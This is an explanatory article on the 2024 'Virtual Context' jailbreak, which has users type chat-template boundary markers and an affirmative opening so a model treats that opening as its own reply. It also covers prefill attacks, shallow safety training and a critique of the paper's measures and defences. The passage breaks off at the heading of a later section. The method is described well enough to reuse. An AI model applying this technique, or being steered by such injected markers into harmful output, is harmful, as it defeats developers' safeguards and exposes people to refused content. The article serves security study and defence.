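# Virtual Context: a 2024 jailbreak that passes user text off as the model's own reply

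## How chat models tell who is speaking, and what was known by mid-2024

Virtual Context is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Yuqi Zhou, Lin Lu, Hanchi Sun, Pan Zhou and Lichao Sun published it in June 2024. It puts the marker that separates user from assistant inside the user's own message, so that the model may take the text after it as the start of its own answer. The attack relies on the model receiving a conversation as one long sequence of numbers, in which markers are the only explicit record of who wrote what.

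### One stream of tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units such as words or parts of words, and converts each token to its own number. Most tokens stand for ordinary text, but developers reserve a few, called special tokens, to mark structure, such as the start or end of a message.

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a base model only continues documents. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which joins the messages into one stream and labels each with its speaker. In March 2023, OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to outside programmers, who send it a list of messages. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* explains that the model still receives this list as a sequence of tokens, in a format called Chat Markup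 Language, or ChatML.

Take a harmless exchange in which a user writes "How are you" and the assistant replies "I am doing well!". In ChatML the stream opens with a special token for the start of a message. Then come the word "user", a line break, the question, and a special token for the end of a message. The server adds a second start-of-message token and the word "assistant", and there it stops, because the next words are the model's to produce. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write the whole prompt as

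x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ means joining end to end, b and e are the tokens that begin and end a message, r₁ and r₂ are the two role labels, and m is what the user typed. The stretch between the user's last word and the assistant's first, here e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂, is the boundary marker. Other templates do the same job with less. Llama-2, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, has a short closing tag in square brackets.

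The model then generates its reply one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the stream and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that means stop. By the time the model produces "well", the words "I am doing" are already part of its input, in the same form as the user's question. The input would be identical if somebody else had put those three words after the same marker.

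### When a user types the marker

Special tokens have a written form that anyone can type. The server's tokenizer settings determine what the model receives when someone does. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, tried this with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Under the default setting, the tokenizer converted the typed assistant marker into the reserved token, number 32001, so the model's input looked as if the server had opened the assistant's turn. Under another setting, it split the same characters into six ordinary tokens that spell the word "assistant" with punctuation around it.

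The setting makes little difference for some templates. Llama-2's closing tag consists of ordinary tokens, so a user's copy can produce the same tokens as the server's. By contrast, a Mistral model whose vocabulary Willison listed in 2024 has reserved entries for tags with the same spelling. Research papers call both kinds "special tokens", although the difference matters for defence.

OpenAI described this danger in its 2023 note on ChatML. The note later disappeared from the company's Python repository, but edwardzjl (2023), a GitHub user, kept a copy under the title *openai's chat markup language*. It shows two ways to write down a conversation. One keeps special tokens and text as separate items in a list. The other puts everything in one string, and OpenAI warned that a user could then insert special tokens by typing them, a weakness it called "similar to SQL injections". In an SQL injection,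 a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command without checking it, so the database executes any command syntax the visitor types. Both weaknesses arise because data and instructions share one string. OpenAI also wrote that explicit boundaries between human and AI text offered a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections.

A few months later, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini came across a real case in GPT-4, which broke off an answer about a tokenizer and continued with an unrelated text about obesity. Carlini (2023) worked out in *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›* that the model had produced the special token that marks the end of a document and then begun a new one. The system ignored this token in user input, so it had an effect only when the model itself wrote it. Carlini guessed that chat training had introduced a separate token for the end of a conversation and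 that nobody had dealt with the older one. OpenAI told Carlini that it was not worried about anyone exploiting the bug, and Carlini too called it "not really an exploit".

In August 2024, shortly after the Virtual Context paper, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI that February, gave a blunt warning. Willison quotes him blaming tokenizers that read special tokens out of the input string, and once more comparing the result to SQL injection. In the fuller text, reposted as *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Karpathy stresses that user input is untrusted data and that the standard tools make it very easy to parse special tokens from it by mistake. Their defaults were thus still unsafe more than a year after OpenAI's note.

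Even a marker that arrives as plain text may have some effect. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal states to estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained it on identical web text inside different role tags, so that it could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With the correct tags, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, so the style of the text had outweighed its label.

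Ye and colleagues found that plain statements of who is speaking could also shift the role a model perceives. They did not test typed boundary markers like those used in Virtual Context, but their result is strong evidence against the hope in OpenAI's note that marked boundaries would eventually solve the problem. It also suggests that splitting a typed marker into ordinary tokens is only a partial remedy.

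### Why the first words of a reply matter

Text with an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is", usually goes on to deliver what it promised. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, so the model continues from a point where, in the words of *INSEP* (2026), "it appears to have already agreed".

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (June 2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues studied how much of a model's safety depends on the first few words of its reply. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions on 330 harmful requests, using GPT-4 to judge the replies. The chat versions opened with a stock refusal about 96% of the time. The researchers then started the base models' replies with refusal openings. These models had no safety training, but with the most effective opening, harmful replies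 fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Even the least effective openings reduced them to 16.4% and 14.1%. So a model can look safe on a test after learning little more than how to start a refusal.

To test whether the chat models had learned little more, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and, at each position, compared the chat model's probabilities for the next token with the base model's. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model predicted the rest much as the base model would.

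A line of arithmetic shows why training can settle there. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(the rest of h | x, h₁)

Pushing the first factor, the probability of the first token h₁, down to zero makes the whole product zero, even if the second factor stays at one. The model then looks perfect on ordinary tests, but when an attacker supplies h₁, only the second factor matters, and training may not have changed it. Qi and colleagues point out that the usual training methods do little to change it. People who write example answers do not write refusals that begin with half a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, harmful openings rarely appear and so are rarely corrected.

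They also tested the remedy this account suggests by further training Llama-2's chat version on 256 examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests counted as answered, before and after this training. The last row shows GCG, an older jailbreak that searches for a string of characters that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

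| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The extra training stopped nearly all prefilling attacks with little loss of general usefulness. It cut GCG's success rate by only half, so shallow training is probably not the only reason GCG works.

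The general claim rests on only two 7-billion-parameter models, from 2023 and early 2024, but later work mostly supports it. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 kinds of prefilled opening on 50 open-weight models from six providers and found every model vulnerable. Among six large recent models, the most effective single kind succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on over 90% for four others. Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, resisted better, but the attack still succeeded on 75% of requests when the attacker could try all 23 kinds. That measure favors the attacker because it allows 115 attempts per request, and one version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests after as many attempts with no prefill. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

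*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a fuller account of the cause. It argues that a refusal, once begun, tends to continue, so the later words of a training example teach the model almost nothing new. It also argues that the weakness isn't limited to the opening of a reply, because harmful text inserted in the middle can also steer what follows.

Safety training can extend beyond the first few tokens of a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. However, *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety training of current models as shallow.

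The boundary marker also seems to play a part in safety. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal states separate harmful from harmless content far more clearly at the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn than at the tokens of the reply itself. If so, a user who can insert a marker is interfering with the place where the model's assessment of harm is clearest.

### Special tokens under study before Virtual Context

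The Virtual Context paper's claim that security research had overlooked special tokens seems doubtful given work from the five months before it appeared. In February 2024, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* that Llama-2's closing tag had a large effect on known jailbreak prompts. Removing the tag from the full template raised the success rate from 3.3% of 23,100 attempts to 13.9%. Two role-play prompts worked better with the tag, and the researchers could not say why. They explicitly called for more study of special tokens.

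*Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, May 2024) tested end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark the end of a text. Adding them to harmful requests raised the success of four existing jailbreaks across 12 open models, in some cases only slightly, but by more than 30 percentage points for GCG on Llama-2. Yu and colleagues also tried common words and rare tokens on one model and found no such gain, which suggests that the token's structural role mattered. They conceded that commercial services can filter out end-of-sequence tokens, and cited Carlini's post as evidence that OpenAI did.

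In early June, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, placed boundary markers inside example dialogues. The attack succeeded against Llama-2 and Llama-3 only when the researchers combined the markers with an automated search for the most effective examples. They did not know GPT-4's own markers, so they used markers from open models. With a single example and no search, one of these markers raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 40% to 60%. GPT-4 had presumably never been trained on that marker as a reserved token, so the gain probably came from text that only looked like structure.

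ChatBug came closest to Virtual Context. Jiang and colleagues observed that the model has to follow a chat template but users don't, so they can ignore the format or write past the end of their message into the space reserved for the reply. In tests on eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, plain harmful requests succeeded at most 22.9% of the time, as judged by a guard model, which screens text for harmful content. When the researchers wrote a tailored opening in the reply's space, the success rate ranged from 31.3% on Llama-2 to 95.2% on Vicuna.

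The measured success rate depended heavily on how successes were counted. With a fixed opening, the attack's success rate on Claude 2.1 was 33.5% when every reply without a stock refusal counted as a success, but 8.5% when the guard model classified the replies. Jiang and colleagues also added their technique to existing jailbreaks, much as Virtual Context does, and raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2 from 32.9% to 68.3%. Training a model on examples of the attack largely stopped it but made the model somewhat less helpful.

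## How Virtual Context works

In *Virtual Context*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024) wanted a way to make a model begin its reply with words the attacker chooses, using few resources. They released a preprint on June 28, 2024, and published the paper that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a large conference on language processing. Three of the five authors worked at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China and two at Lehigh University in the United States. The published version describes the same method as the preprint and adds a short test against defences. Readers may have trouble tracing it because its first page names a different conference, EACL, and the publication record gives co-author Hanchi Sun's first name as Ryan.

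Existing attacks such as GCG used search to make the model open its reply with the intended words. Zhou and colleagues objected that the search takes many rounds of computation for every request and, because it is partly random, does not always work. They proposed writing the opening themselves and getting the model to treat it as something it had already produced.

The paper's explanation relies on two premises. The first is that when a user types a boundary marker, the model treats the text after it as its own. The second is that an affirmative opening makes the model more likely to comply. Work on prefilling had already supported the second premise well, so the first is the one that needs checking.

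### The formal model

Let I be the text a user types, and t₁ to tₙ its tokens. In an ordinary exchange, the model receives

Tokenize(I) = BOS ∘ t₁…tₙ ∘ SEP

where ∘ means joining end to end, BOS is a token for the beginning of the sequence, and SEP is the boundary marker. The name SEP goes back to BERT, a 2018 language model that used a token of that name to separate a question from its answer. Here it stands for whatever marker the target model has. The reply then runs until the model produces EOS, the token for the end of a sequence:

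Gen(BOS ∘ t₁…tₙ ∘ SEP) = tₙ₊₁…tₙ₊ₗ ∘ EOS

The l tokens before EOS are the reply. If I is "What is the capital of France?", the model receives BOS, the question and SEP, and generates something like "The capital of France is Paris", followed by EOS. In practice the server adds BOS and SEP and can also inspect the user's text, although Zhou and colleagues write as if the model added these tokens.

In the attack, the user types a marker too, which splits the message into a prefix p and a suffix s:

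I = p ∘ SEP ∘ s

The model should then treat p as the user's message and s as the start of its own reply. The name "virtual context" refers to this supposed start.

Suppose a user sends the question about France, then a marker, then "Ahoy! The capital of France is". Assistants rarely open with "Ahoy!" unless asked. If the model treats these words as its own, it should continue mid-sentence with "Paris" and perhaps keep talking like a sailor. If it treats them as part of the user's message, it should start a new sentence and may remark on the odd greeting.

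### Standalone attack and add-on

For a jailbreak, the suffix is an affirmative opening, O, and the whole message becomes

I = x ⊕ T ∘ SEP ∘ O

where x is the harmful request and T is material from an existing jailbreak. The symbol ⊕ covers two operations here: placing x in the blank of a ready-made template, or adding a string of characters after x.

Virtual Context can be used without T, as a standalone attack that consists of a request, a marker and an opening. Including T makes it an add-on to one of four base attacks. GCG supplies a string found by search. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the more successful prompts over many generations. DeepInception places the request in a fixed template of nested scenes. PAIR has a language model rewrite the prompt for up to 20 rounds, based on the target's replies.

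The researchers used the fixed words "Sure, here is" followed by the text of the request as O. This let them automate the experiments instead of writing each O by hand, though they conceded that it might not be the best choice for attacks built on long templates.

### What the attacker needs to know, and what the attack costs

Zhou and colleagues assume a black-box setting, in which the attacker can send prompts and read replies but knows nothing about the model's architecture, parameters or sampling settings. The one exception is that the attacker knows the boundary marker. Anyone can look this up in an open model's published files, but they admit it is harder to find for a closed model.

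Virtual Context is mainly useful when someone else's server builds the prompt and the attacker controls only the user's message. People who run an open model on their own computers have little use for it, since standard software lets them prefill the reply directly. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documents a setting that leaves the last assistant message open so that the model continues it. The marker is public for open models, but an attacker may have to guess it for a closed one, as the researchers did for two of their five models.

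The paper compares computing requirements by counting passes through the model. A forward pass runs the model on an input. A backward pass calculates how changes to that input would alter the result and requires access to the model's parameters.

| Kind of attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search on the target model | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
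| Gradient-based search on another model, then transfer | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Black-box search | 1 to 100 | none |
| Virtual Context | 1 | none |

The single pass must mean that the attacker submits one prompt without first searching for it, since generating any reply takes one pass per token. The figure also applies only to the standalone form. An attacker who adds Virtual Context to GCG still has to run GCG's search, which requires the parameters of some model, though not necessarily the target's.

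Virtual Context still needs far fewer forward passes than GCG. Zhou and colleagues found that a GCG string optimized for one request rarely worked for another, and estimated that their 104 test requests would take about 100 separate runs. At the rates in the table, that would be between one and ten million forward passes, compared with 104 for Virtual Context. The advantage over black-box search is far smaller. There may be no advantage over a fixed template such as DeepInception, which also needs no search. The comparison leaves out such templates.

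### Which markers the researchers inserted

The formal model treats SEP as a single reserved symbol. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues list the templates of the three open models they use, Vicuna, Mixtral and LLaMa-2. The model developers' documentation indicates that none of them uses a reserved token between the user's text and the reply.

Mixtral encloses the user's message in a pair of tags in square brackets. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B* describes these tags as "regular strings" and uses the term "special tokens" only for the marks that begin and end a sequence. Mistral AI's *special_tokens_map.json* for the base model adds only a token for unknown text. The company later reserved vocabulary entries 3 and 4 for the tags, which is why they have reserved entries in the Mistral vocabulary that Willison listed. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization &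 Chat Templates* dates this change to the second version of its tokenizer, and this Mixtral model used the first.

LLaMa-2 uses similar tags. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists them under "Special Tokens", which may be where the paper's wording comes from. But daryl149's copy of *llama-2-7b-chat-hf / tokenizer_config.json*, from a smaller version of the model, lists only tokens for the beginning, the end and unknown text. Meta's reference code joins the tags and the user's message into one string and encodes it all as text. Vicuna marks each speaker with just an ordinary word and a colon, and uses a reserved token only after the assistant's reply, according to FastChat, the project that released the model.

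"Special token injection", the phrase in the paper's subtitle, is therefore a poor description of what happened with these three models. The attack may work just as well with plain-text markers, because a typed copy can match the server's marker. It may also be harder to stop, since a tokenizer setting that keeps users from producing reserved tokens has no effect on ordinary text. The server has to search for the marker's spelling instead. Meta's reference code does this and returns an error instead of a reply if a message contains one of the tags. A plainly typed tag would have failed there, but Zhou and colleagues do not say which software they used to run LLaMa-2.

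The doubt is more serious for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues did not have OpenAI's templates, so they inserted tokens declared for GPT-2, a 2019 model, and acknowledged that they had not confirmed compatibility. GPT-2 was not a chat model. Its reserved token, shown in an example in Raschka's *Extending the Tiktoken BPE Tokenizer with New Tokens*, marks the end of a text. It does not mark the switch from user to assistant, so it is not a SEP in the paper's sense. OpenAI's instructions for its tokenizer library show the chat markers as separate entries, and gotoken, an independent version of the tokenizer, lists them alongside the end-of-text token.

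The inserted token may also not have reached the GPT models in its reserved form. Carlini found in 2023 that OpenAI's chat system ignored the end-of-text token in user input. A contributor to OpenAI's developer forum wrote, in *What are the custom special tokens in tiktoken/token libraries?*, that the company's services do not convert typed special tokens into reserved ones, except for end-of-text on the older interface for plain text completion. This is only one user's account, but it is consistent with Carlini's finding. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 therefore probably received either no marker or ordinary text that resembled one. Such text can still help an attack, as Zheng and colleagues found with markers from open models. But if GPT-4 received no reserved token, a successful attack on it is weak evidence that the model processed the user's text as its own reply.

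The example prompt in the paper's appendix also disguises the spelling of the request. The researchers write that this second technique improves the results and that experiments showed the virtual context to be the core of the method, but they give no figures for either claim. If they used the disguise throughout, a successful attack could result from the marker, the affirmative opening, the disguise or any combination of them. The paper lacks a simple control, the same request and opening with no marker between them, so its comparisons cannot isolate the marker's contribution.

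### The server's own marker

The formal model has a consequence that Zhou and colleagues do not discuss. The server adds its own SEP after everything the user has typed, including the typed marker and the opening. Putting the split message into their first formula gives

Tokenize(p ∘ SEP ∘ s) = BOS ∘ p ∘ SEP ∘ s ∘ SEP

In a true prefill attack, the stream ends with s, and the model has to continue from there. In Virtual Context, it ends with a genuine marker from the server, which in training came just before a new reply. In the example about France, this puts the model at the start of a turn, where it can write a new sentence or, if the request is harmful, refuse. A true prefill would leave it in the middle of "The capital of France is", where "Paris" is almost the only sensible next word. The server's marker may also give the model a second chance to recognize a harmful request, because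 *Any-Depth Alignment* found the clearest internal signs of harm at such markers.

Hugging Face's software has one setting for starting a reply and another for continuing one. The first adds the tokens that open a new assistant message, and the second removes the tokens that would close the last message. A programmer who turns on both gets an error. Someone who can only type into the user's message cannot choose between these settings.

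The result differs somewhat between templates. With ChatML, the server closes the user's message after s and then opens a new assistant turn. With LLaMa-2 and Mixtral, it adds a second closing tag, so the stream has one opening tag, two closing tags, and no end-of-sequence token after the supposed first reply. A correctly built conversation never looks like this, so training gives the model little guidance on how to respond, and it is hard to predict whether the typed marker or the genuine one will have more influence.

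The paper's main illustration suggests that the models were starting new replies rather than continuing the attacker's text. Each successful reply shown there begins with one of the two agreeing sentences that the attacker had already typed, and a model continuing such a sentence would not need to repeat it. To test whether the deception works, Zhou and colleagues also measure Matching, the share of replies that begin with an affirmative opening. Matching was zero when they added Virtual Context to AutoDAN on GPT-4, so it cannot include the words that the attacker supplied. A high score must mean that the model wrote an agreeing opening of its own.

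That is still useful to an attacker, because a prompt that seems to contain one agreement may make another more likely, much as an example dialogue does. But it gives the attacker less control than prefilling, because the model still has to choose its first words. Later experiments confirmed that markers added by the server interfere with the attack.

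## What the authors measured and recommended in 2024

### Requests, models and measures

Zhou and colleagues drew 104 harmful requests at random from the public collection AdvBench and took another 100 from MaliciousInstruct. AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG. They tested the attack on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B, Mixtral and LLaMa-2-70B. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the figures describe the defences of 2023 and early 2024.

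The four base attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, DeepInception and PAIR. At each step of its search, GCG uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. AutoDAN starts from handwritten role-play prompts, so the results stay readable. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) and *DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attacks of the same names, and *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR.

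Zhou and colleagues used three measures. Attack success rate (ASR) counts a reply as a success if it contains none of 37 refusal phrases and attempts the harmful task. The paper gives no procedure for judging whether a reply attempts the task, so most results presumably depended on the phrase list. Matching compares replies with a list of affirmative openings. HarmScore is GPT-4's rating of a reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5.

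### Results with and without a base attack

The table gives averages over the five models. The last row compares Virtual Context as a standalone attack with simply sending the harmful request.

| Base attack | ASR alone | ASR with Virtual Context | HarmScore alone | HarmScore with Virtual Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 10.42% | 65.38% | 1.54 | 3.73 |
| AutoDAN | 37.52% | 74.61% | 3.41 | 3.43 |
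| DeepInception | 55.84% | 73.88% | 2.90 | 3.41 |
| PAIR | 29.40% | 68.87% | 1.75 | 2.92 |
| None | about 1% | 54.62% | 1.27 | 3.82 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "approximately 40%" across the four base attacks, which is a mean gain of 37.4 percentage points in success rate. In relative terms, GCG's success rate rose more than sixfold and DeepInception's by about a third.

The attack success rate rose in 18 of the 20 pairings of a model with a base attack. With 104 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so the two smallest gains, about five points each, could be chance. The two drops were larger, and both were with DeepInception, which fell from 89.77% to 67.31% on GPT-3.5 and from 76.92% to 59.81% on Vicuna.

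Zhou and colleagues suggest that DeepInception's long template drew the models' attention away from the marker, and that adding text to handmade templates easily breaks them. The explanation based on length fits the open models poorly, since Matching on LLaMa-2 was 100% with the long prompts of AutoDAN and DeepInception but 76% with GCG's short ones, and Mixtral showed the same pattern. Another possibility is that the added opening exposed the request hidden in the nested scenes by repeating it in plain words.

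GCG's gain was large partly because its initial success rate was low. Zhou and colleagues produced its strings on LLaMa-2 and reused them on the other four models. Liu and colleagues had already found that, on a smaller Vicuna model, GCG succeeded on 97% of requests with strings tuned to that model but on only 14% with strings from Llama-2. Zhou and colleagues measured 13.46% for GCG on Vicuna. The comparison is fair for attackers who cannot see a model's parameters, because they face the same limitation, but it doesn't show how much Virtual Context would add to GCG with strings tuned to the target model.

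PAIR may also have performed worse than it could have. It succeeded on 28.47% of requests to Vicuna-13B in the Virtual Context tests, whereas Chao and colleagues reported 100% on 50 AdvBench requests. The two studies judged success differently, however.

The estimate that GCG would need about 100 separate runs for the 104 requests is also questionable. Zou and colleagues optimized a single string on 25 requests at once, and it then worked on 84% of 100 new requests to a small Llama-2 model.

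Perhaps the most informative result in the paper comes from testing Virtual Context alone, without a base attack. It succeeded on 74.04% of requests to GPT-3.5, 71.15% to Vicuna, 50.00% to LLaMa-2, 43.31% to GPT-4 and 34.62% to Mixtral. The same requests sent plainly succeeded less than 4% of the time on every model.

The strength of Virtual Context on its own accounts for much of the gain from adding it to existing jailbreaks. Combining it with a base attack raised the average attack success rate (ASR) by only 11 to 20 points over Virtual Context alone. On LLaMa-2, adding GCG lowered the ASR from 50.00% to 39.42%. Virtual Context alone also had a higher average HarmScore than any of the four combinations. It was the stronger component in three of the four, although the paper presents it mainly as an aid to existing jailbreaks. The main exception is GPT-4, where all four combinations reached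 an ASR of at least 69%, far above either component alone.

A year earlier, Zou and colleagues had run a test that partly substitutes for the missing no-marker control. They asked models to start their reply with "Sure, here's", which raised the success rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4. Just asking for an agreeable start therefore seems unlikely to explain Virtual Context's results. But besides adding the marker, Virtual Context writes the opening out in full and may have used disguised spelling throughout, so the marker may not explain the whole difference.

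### Opening length, sampling and perplexity

Zhou and colleagues tried openings of four lengths on Mixtral and LLaMa-2. HarmScore was highest at length 10 on both models and lower at 20. They reason that "Sure," alone gives the model too little direction, while a long opening activates its safety training. On Mixtral, however, the score rose from 3.26 at length 20 to 4.01 at length 30, so the evidence for a single best length is weak.

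The researchers tested the standalone attack on the MaliciousInstruct requests while varying three settings that control how randomly a model picks each token. The attack succeeded at least 40% of the time on LLaMa-2 and 30% on Mixtral in nearly all configurations, so its success did not depend on one particular setting.

The last of these tests concerned perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

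log PPL = −(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

so a string of gibberish scores high and fluent prose scores low. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that a filter based on perplexity caught nearly every GCG prompt, at the price of rejecting 6 to 9% of ordinary ones.

Zhou and colleagues report that their prompts had a perplexity two orders of magnitude lower than that of the plain requests, and conclude that the attack can evade some filters. They do not report testing it against any filter. The perplexity is probably low partly because the opening restates the request, and models predict repeated text easily. Adding Virtual Context to GCG also leaves GCG's gibberish in the prompt, so a filter that checks short stretches of text should still find it.

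### How far to trust the success rates

Using a list of refusal phrases to judge attacks can cause errors in both directions. Liu and colleagues noticed that models sometimes went off topic without refusing, which the list counts as a success, or answered in full but added a warning, which it may count as a refusal. Chao and colleagues compared GCG's original list with the majority view of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and replies. The list matched the experts' majority view 80% of the time. It counted 23% of the failed attacks as successes and 16% of the successful attacks as failures.

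HarmScore provides a check on ASR. Adding Virtual Context to AutoDAN doubled its average ASR but raised its average HarmScore only from 3.41 to 3.43. On Vicuna, AutoDAN's ASR rose by five points while its HarmScore fell from 4.16 to 2.11.

The figures for Mixtral suggest a reason. AutoDAN alone had an ASR of 44.23% there and a HarmScore of 4.14. Suppose that GPT-4 had given every counted success the maximum of 5 and every counted refusal the minimum of 1. The average would then have been

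0.4423 × 5 + 0.5577 × 1 = 2.77

The reported score is far higher. If both measures cover the same replies, GPT-4 must have rated many of the "refusals" as harmful. The phrase list includes "never", "cannot" and "is not", which are common in ordinary prose, so a long role-play answer could easily contain one. Using the list probably undercounted AutoDAN's own successes, which would inflate the gain from Virtual Context.

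The evidence is stronger for some models and attacks. Virtual Context raised HarmScore with all four base attacks on GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, the two models that best resisted those attacks, and on all five models with GCG and PAIR. These gains are too consistent to be an artefact of the phrase list. But HarmScore also has a weakness, because its published rating instructions don't include the original request. GPT-4 therefore judged how harmful a text was without checking whether it answered the question.

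### Whether Matching tests the deception

Zhou and colleagues say the rise in Matching verifies their central hypothesis, that the model mistakes the attacker's text for its own. Matching and ASR are only loosely connected in their results for GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, all with Virtual Context added.

| Base attack | GPT-4: Matching | GPT-4: ASR | LLaMa-2: Matching | LLaMa-2: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
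| GCG | 6.73% | 74.04% | 75.96% | 39.42% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 84.23% | 100% | 82.69% |
| DeepInception | 1.92% | 69.23% | 100% | 84.62% |
| PAIR | 46.23% | 75.27% | 71.15% | 73.08% |

A model that continued the attacker's opening would not need to repeat it, so the 100% on LLaMa-2 and the low scores on GPT-4 are both poor evidence of whether the deception worked. Counting replies that start mid-sentence, as in the earlier example about France, would have been a more direct test.

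Zhou and colleagues attribute the low Matching on GPT-4 to long templates and to being unsure which markers GPT-4 uses. Length cannot fully explain it, because GCG's prompts are short and Matching was still only 6.73%. If GPT-4 did not recognize the marker, the opening or the disguised spelling probably produced the success rates of 69 to 84%.

The list of affirmative openings is also loose enough to include "You are", so a reply that began "You are asking for something illegal" could count as agreement. The paper's example prompt disguises both the request and the affirmative opening, and asks the model to restore the hidden text. A model could therefore produce "Sure, here is" just by following that instruction.

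With GCG on LLaMa-2, Matching was 36.5 points higher than ASR, so more than a third of replies opened with apparent agreement but were still counted as failed attacks. Either the model agreed at first and then did not comply, or one of the two phrase lists misclassified the replies.

### Defences and recommendations

The defence test in the November version covered three existing methods, none of which targets the marker:

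- Paraphrasing has a second model reword the user's message before the target model reads it. Jain and colleagues, who tested it against GCG, hoped that rewording would keep the meaning of an ordinary request but lose the exact tokens on which an attack depends. They warned that it can also make answers worse.
- In-context defence, from *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), puts example conversations before the user's message. In each one, a user makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses.
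- Self-reminders, from Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, surround the user's message with instructions to answer responsibly. Against Virtual Context, a reminder at the end would separate the attacker's opening from the start of the real reply.

The table shows the ASR of each attack under each defence.

| Defence | Virtual Context | PAIR | AutoDAN | DeepInception |
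|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.92% | 35.57% | 32.69% | 20.19% |
| Paraphrasing | 23.08% | 18.26% | 8.65% | 10.58% |
| In-context examples | 28.85% | 25.00% | 14.42% | 8.65% |
| Self-reminder | 25.96% | 24.04% | 21.15% | 12.50% |

Virtual Context had the highest attack success rate under every defence, but its lead over PAIR shrank from 16 percentage points to between two and five. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it significantly outperforms the other attacks under defence, but if they used the same 104 requests, its lead over PAIR is only two to five requests, which could easily be chance. The defences cut Virtual Context's success rate by 44 to 56% and PAIR's by 30 to 49%, so in relative terms they worked better against Virtual Context.

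Paraphrasing had the largest effect, as expected if the attack depends on an exact marker, but 23% of requests still succeeded. The paper doesn't report whether the marker survived the paraphrasing, so those requests may have succeeded without it.

The defence table also doesn't identify the target model, and its figures without a defence match none of the five models' results in the main experiments. This matters because a defence's effect can vary a good deal between models. Li and colleagues tested self-reminders and in-context examples against DeepInception, using a graded harmfulness score whose minimum seems to be 20%. With either defence, the score fell from 41.6% to about 21% on GPT-4 but rose slightly on GPT-3.5, from 55.6% to about 60%.

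Zhou and colleagues proposed no technical defence. They recommended that model providers add Virtual Context to their red-teaming (attacking their own systems to find weaknesses) and called for research into other special tokens. Even with the new table, they still write in the November version that they had done no comprehensive defence testing, and they call the effectiveness of existing defences "uncharted territory". They did not test the simplest countermeasure, rejecting any message that contains the marker, although Meta's reference code for LLaMa-2 already rejected such messages.

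## Later tests and defences, 2025 to 2026

### An independent retest

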